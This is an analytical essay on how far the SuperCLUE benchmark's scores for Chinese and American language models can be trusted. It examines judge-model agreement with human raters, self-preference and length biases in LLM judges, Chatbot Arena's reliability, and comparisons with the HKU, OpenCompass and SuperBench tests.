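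The choice of judge models affects both numbers. Suppose four judges each mark answers from 1 to 5, and the team replaces one with a stricter judge that always gives one mark less. Every model's average falls by a quarter of a mark, or 5 points if the team converts marks out of 5 into a score out of 100. That drop is larger than the lead ChinAI called significant, even though the answers haven't changed.

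Testers can partly correct for a change of scale between editions by including the same models in both and using their scores to convert one scale into the other. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo allow a rough conversion. They were 14 points apart in October 2023 and only 3.8 apart in the test that SenseTime quoted in spring 2024, so one point in spring equalled about 3.7 points in October. GPT-4 Turbo's lead of just over 4 points in April 2024 would then be about 15 points on the October scale, where its lead over Kimi had been about 17. The lead may therefore have shrunk only slightly, despite the apparent fall from 17 points to 4.

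This conversion is crude. OpenAI had updated GPT-4 Turbo in the meantime, and the spring score for GPT-4 came from the web version. The conversion also assumes that the new questions and judges changed the scale in the same way for every model. If the new test suited Chinese models better, or the new judges scored their style higher, a conversion based on two American models would not show it.

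## Whether scores given by a model can be trusted

One argument for letting a model grade other models is that grading by hand takes a lot of work. In April 2024 SuperCLUE put 2,194 questions to 32 models, which makes about 70,000 answers. At a minute each, one person would need almost 1,200 hours to mark them, and a careful test has several people mark each answer. The argument also assumes that a strong judge model gives much the same marks as people. If both points hold, the judge's ranking can stand in for a human one.

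The first premise holds for a test of that size, but a team can choose a smaller test. In January 2024, HKU Business School had people rate 14 models on more than 400 language and safety prompts. The argument depends more on the second premise, which requires more than general agreement. A judge that is right nine times in ten can still put two closely matched models in the wrong order if its mistakes all favour the same one.

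### SuperCLUE's own checks

For the July 2023 paper, Xu and colleagues had both GPT-4 and human raters choose between a model's answer and ChatGPT's. The models' average win rates under the two kinds of judge had a correlation of 0.80, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

The paper describes the correlation of 0.80 between GPT-4's scores and people's as "a high agreement of 80%", but a correlation doesn't measure how often two sets of scores match. It would still be 0.80 if GPT-4 had given every model 15 points more than people did. The paper also doesn't give the number of raters or the size of the "subset" of answers they saw. If the comparison had one point for each of the eleven models, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation would run from about 0.4 to 0.95.

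The other check compared GPT-4's verdicts on two-turn dialogues with users' votes. The reported correlation of 0.90 covers only five Chinese models. The paper also gives vote results for Claude-instant and for RWKV-world-7B, a small open-weight model, and including them lowers the correlation to about 0.69. RWKV came last by a wide margin in GPT-4's verdicts but ranked above two Chinese models, Ziya-13B and MOSS, in users' votes. The voting site chose opponents by rating, so RWKV may have faced weaker ones. A bigger problem for measuring the gap is that GPT-4 has no vote result, so the votes could not test its lead.

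ChinAI describes two more checks in the April 2024 edition. The team drew 100 questions at random and reviewed the judges' marks by hand. On average, the four judges agreed with people 93.80 per cent of the time. The scores also correlated very highly with those of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one.

If the 100 questions count as 100 independent trials, the true agreement was probably between 87 and 97 per cent. That rules out judges that are wrong a quarter of the time. But there were only about ten questions for each of the ten abilities, too few to tell a judge that is good at marking code from a mediocre one. An average also can't show whether the disagreements favoured GPT-4 Turbo.

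The agreement rate gives a rough limit on how far the scores could be off. If agreement meant an identical mark, the same rate applied to GPT-4 Turbo's answers, and every disagreement gave it one mark too many out of 5, its average would be 0.062 marks too high, or about 1.2 points out of 100. That is less than its lead of more than 4 points over the best Chinese models, but an error of that size could erase a lead of 0.9 points, like the one SenseTime announced that spring.

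Evidence from outside the SuperCLUE team is mixed. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) cites the English test MT-Bench, where GPT-4's judgements agreed with people's over 80 per cent of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. But the paper adds that this agreement does not show that a model can judge reliably in every subject or under every marking scheme.

HKU Business School found much lower agreement in Chinese. GPT-4 Turbo without extra training matched people's preferences in fewer than 45 per cent of comparisons, so the school replaced it as a judge with a version of GPT-3.5 that it had trained on human preferences. That model agreed with people more than 65 per cent of the time.

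Part of the shortfall may come from how the school measured agreement. No rater had compared two answers directly, so the school treated the answer with the higher average rating as the preferred one, however small the difference. A judge that often declared a tie would do badly on that measure. When the school left out pairs less than 0.2 apart on its seven-point scale, the trained judge's agreement rose to between 72 and 77 per cent, depending on the task. Choosing the better of two similar answers is also harder than marking one answer from 1 to 5, which may explain much of the gap between 45 per cent and SuperCLUE's 93.80.

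### When GPT-4 grades GPT-4

A judge model may favour its own answers or those of closely related models, which is known as self-preference. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) measured this by having eight models judge pairs of answers that people had already voted on in Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 had the strongest bias of the eight.

| | GPT-4 chose its own answer | GPT-4 chose the other answer |
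|---|---|---|
| People preferred GPT-4's answer | 1,852 | 108 |
| People preferred the other answer | 160 | 118 |

GPT-4's verdict matched people's 94.5 per cent of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5 per cent of the time when they preferred the other one. The errors in the two directions largely cancel out, so GPT-4's win rate in these comparisons was similar whether people judged (87.6 per cent) or GPT-4 did (89.9 per cent).

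The effect would grow as rivals caught up. If people had split their votes evenly and GPT-4's two rates had stayed the same, GPT-4 would have given itself 76 per cent of the wins. The real figure would probably be lower, because some of the 278 votes against GPT-4 must reflect one user's odd taste rather than a worse answer from GPT-4.

A judge may also prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) tested this on tasks with known right answers and found that much of the stronger models' self-preference coincided with better performance. Judges still showed a harmful preference for their own wrong answers, mainly on questions they had trouble answering.

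Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, asked whether even those cases show favouritism, since a judge that can't solve a problem may be guessing. They took questions that a judge had got wrong, replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer, and measured how often the judge voted for the replacement. On average, this uncertainty accounted for 89.6 per cent of the self-preference in earlier experiments, and about half of the results lost statistical significance.

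Some bias remained after the correction, including in stronger models. In one set of open-ended tasks, three small versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 no longer showed self-preference, but the versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters still favoured their own inferior answers by 9 and 12 percentage points.

In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) collected human ratings of 5,364 answers from nine models and estimated how much higher each judge model scored its own answers than others of equal quality. GPT-4o favoured its own answers, and GPT judges also favoured other GPT models. The increase was around 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as the difference between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

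Self-preference would most likely widen the gap in SuperCLUE. It could affect the July 2023 results in two ways, because GPT-4 judged its own answers and every Chinese model was compared with ChatGPT, another OpenAI product. But a bias of two or three points is far too small to explain GPT-4's lead of almost 37 points over MiniMax on the open-ended questions. GPT-4 also led by 10 points on multiple choice, which needs no judge. In April 2024 there were four judges, so two extra points from one of them would have raised GPT-4 Turbo's average by only half a point.

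The judge that HKU Business School trained from GPT-3.5 did much worse. It compared more than 19,000 pairs of answers on four tasks, in both orders and without the models' names. Its ranking implied that GPT-3.5 would beat GPT-4 in about 70 per cent of comparisons, although human raters had put GPT-4 slightly ahead on all four tasks. The school suspected that the judge favoured answers from the model it was trained from. GPT-4 came only fifth, behind two Chinese models, so an OpenAI judge does not always help OpenAI's other models.

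### Length

Judge models tend to choose the longer of two answers. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four judges compare summaries of 200 articles, and the longer summary won about 74 per cent of the decided pairs. The difference in length between winner and loser averaged only 13 or 14 words.

The longer summary may have been the better one. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that longer answers received higher marks, but the link effectively disappeared once they took human ratings into account. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separated length from quality by testing judges on padded answers and on answers with the end cut off. Three judges preferred the padded answers, Claude slightly preferred the originals, and all four nearly always chose complete answers over truncated ones. The bias toward longer answers therefore depends heavily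 on which model is judging.

People also prefer longer answers. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of speech models, measured this preference at 17.3 per cent among judge models and 12.9 per cent among human raters. If SuperCLUE aims to predict what users like, only the difference of about 4 percentage points counts as an error.

The judge's preference for length could widen or narrow the gap, depending on whether GPT-4 or the Chinese models gave longer answers. Xu and colleagues don't report answer lengths. They say they "mitigated" the judge's preferences for length and position, but don't explain how.

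### Mistakes the judge misses

The July 2023 paper includes a riddle about a ball that comes back. GPT-4 rejected the answer that referred to gravity, which is close to the usual solution. It noted the reference to gravity but marked the answer down for not explaining how to spin the ball, and praised the other answer as closer to "the reference answer". So either the reference answer was also wrong or GPT-4 misapplied it.

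With GPT-4 as the judge, GPT-4 won or tied every open-ended comparison with ChatGPT in calculation and logic. Yet when the same single-turn questions were multiple choice, it got only 53 per cent right in calculation and 40 per cent in logic. This could happen without any bias, because a wrong answer can still beat ChatGPT's and two wrong answers can tie. But a model that gives a wrong answer is also likely to accept that answer when it acts as judge. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that GPT judges favoured their own answers more on logical correctness than on most other qualities.

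A GPT-4 judge may also misjudge answers that depend on knowledge of Chinese culture. HKU Business School found that only ERNIE Bot 4 and Tongyi Qianwen 2, and not the GPT models, could write poems to the fixed patterns of Song-dynasty lyrics. A GPT-4 judge may well overlook a broken pattern in its own poem and give a Chinese model no credit for a correct one. This would make the gap look wider than it is on the tasks where Chinese models are strongest.

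Other missed errors would narrow the gap. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* warns that judges reward a confident tone even when the content is wrong, and a weak model can sound as confident as a strong one. When the judge guesses, results also move towards a draw, which helps the weaker model.

The usual remedy for self-preference, a model's tendency to favor its own answers, is to give the judge the right answer. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) found little self-preference among judges that had the right answer to each question. Giving the judge the answer works for arithmetic and factual questions, but a request for a poem or advice has no single right answer.

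### Chatbot Arena as a yardstick

SuperCLUE's high correlation with Chatbot Arena supports its scores only as far as the Arena's own rankings are reliable. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that a few companies could test several private versions of a model there and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

Choosing the best of many results raises a score even if no version is better than the others. With 27 equally good versions, the top one will score about two standard deviations too high on average by luck. If chance typically moves a score by 10 points, the published result would be about 20 points too high.

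Access to the Arena's data was also unequal. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7 per cent. Even limited extra Arena data could improve a model's performance by up to 112 per cent on ArenaHard, a test drawn from Arena questions.

Llama 4 came out a year after SuperCLUE's check, so its 27 versions can't have distorted that comparison. But the study undermines the idea that the Arena neutrally records what people prefer. If the Arena favored the big American companies, comparing SuperCLUE with it could have missed a similar bias in SuperCLUE. Xu and colleagues also describe the Arena as designed for English users. Moreover, a list that runs from very weak to very strong models will give a high correlation even if the top few are in the wrong order, and the gap with GPT-4 depends on those few.

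### Secret questions and missing code

L-Squared and Zhang cited a Chinese media article's complaint that SuperCLUE's overall method "lacks transparency". They added that the SuperCLUE team seemed to have discontinued its voting site, which had been the main source of human judgments.

Users had similar complaints. The open issues on CLUEbenchmark's GitHub page include the question about how to get from the paper's metrics to the leaderboard, and a request from 4 January 2024 for Python code that would run the automatic evaluation on a given model. In August 2023, another user asked whether a joke question about the comedian Guo Degang's reading ability as a toddler tested reasoning or language understanding. The answer affects a model's scores in those two categories, if not its total.

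Keeping the questions secret makes sense because public questions can end up in a model's training data, and the model then scores well by having seen the answers. HKU Business School tried to avoid this by using recent school exams, largely unpublished university exams and arithmetic problems with new numbers.

Keeping the questions secret gives less protection than it seems to, because a company that runs its own API receives every question the tester sends. Secrecy also doesn't justify withholding the scoring formula, the judge's instructions or the code, since none of these would reveal the answers. The team could publish old questions once it had replaced them. As things stood, outsiders could not repeat the test or find out how much of a gap in scores came from the judge.

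Money from ranked companies could also bias the scores, but neither the July 2023 paper nor the accounts in ChinAI and ChinaTalk mention any payments or investments from them. The paper ends with a plan to "provide evaluation services", which would create a conflict of interest if the customers also appeared in the ranking. This plan is a reason to ask for disclosure, but it is not evidence of favouritism.

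### Other tests from early 2024

Three other tests of Chinese and foreign models came out within about four months of the annual report. HKU Business School's test ranked ERNIE Bot 4 first in Chinese, while foreign models did better in the other two. The school used human raters, but the parts of its score show that ERNIE Bot 4's lead did not come from a human preference that judge models had missed.

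| Part of the HKU test | Weight | ERNIE Bot 4 | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 40.56% | 80.03 | 82.59 |
| School and university subjects | 32.22% | 73.07 | 67.82 |
| Safety | 27.22% | 68.25 | 67.25 |
| Total | | 74.58 | 73.66 |

GPT-4 Turbo was ahead in language, where people rated nearly all the tasks. ERNIE Bot 4 came first mainly because of the subject exams, which had an answer key. Li, Jiang and Liu (2025) give the same explanation in the published version of the study, *AI Development and Innovation*. The exams were in Chinese, and some subjects, such as history and geography, focused more on Chinese content.

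The weights were the average of those proposed by nine experts. GPT-4 Turbo would have come first if language had counted for more than about 56 per cent and the other two parts had shrunk in proportion. The school placed the two models in the same top tier, along with Tongyi Qianwen 2.

GPT-4 Turbo came first in OpenCompass 2.0, the Shanghai AI Lab's test, with 61.8 points out of 100. Chen Kai, a scientist at the lab, told Liu that the Chinese models just below it were not its equals, because their reasoning was weaker. In the HKU test, the separate reasoning task, one of nine equally weighted language tasks, made up about 4.5 per cent of the total score, although the mathematics and science exams also required some reasoning.

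SuperBench, from Tsinghua University, tested 14 models in March 2024. Le reports in *Baidu and Zhipu AI's large language models top Chinese generative AI rankings* that foreign models led overall, with "obvious gaps" in acting in real-world environments and in writing code, which the HKU test did not cover. 环球网 covered the same results in an article favourable to Baidu, stressing that ERNIE Bot 4.0 beat the GPT-4 models in understanding Chinese and came first in safety. Tsinghua had a clearer conflict of interest than SuperCLUE, since one of its professors founded Zhipu AI, whose GLM-4 was near the top of the Chinese models. But that interest is unlikely to have led it to rank foreign models first, which makes the overall result more believable.

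So the choice of tasks and weights explains most of the disagreement, and the use of human raters explains little. But the raters do affect the gap between OpenAI's own models. In the HKU test, people rated GPT-4 Turbo only 2 points above GPT-4 in language, while the trained judge model placed Turbo first by a wide margin and GPT-4 fifth. SuperCLUE's October 2023 ranking put the two 14 points apart. If a judge model inflated that gap in the same way, it also inflated the 17-point gap between GPT-4 Turbo and Kimi, but not the 3-point gap between GPT-4 and Kimi.
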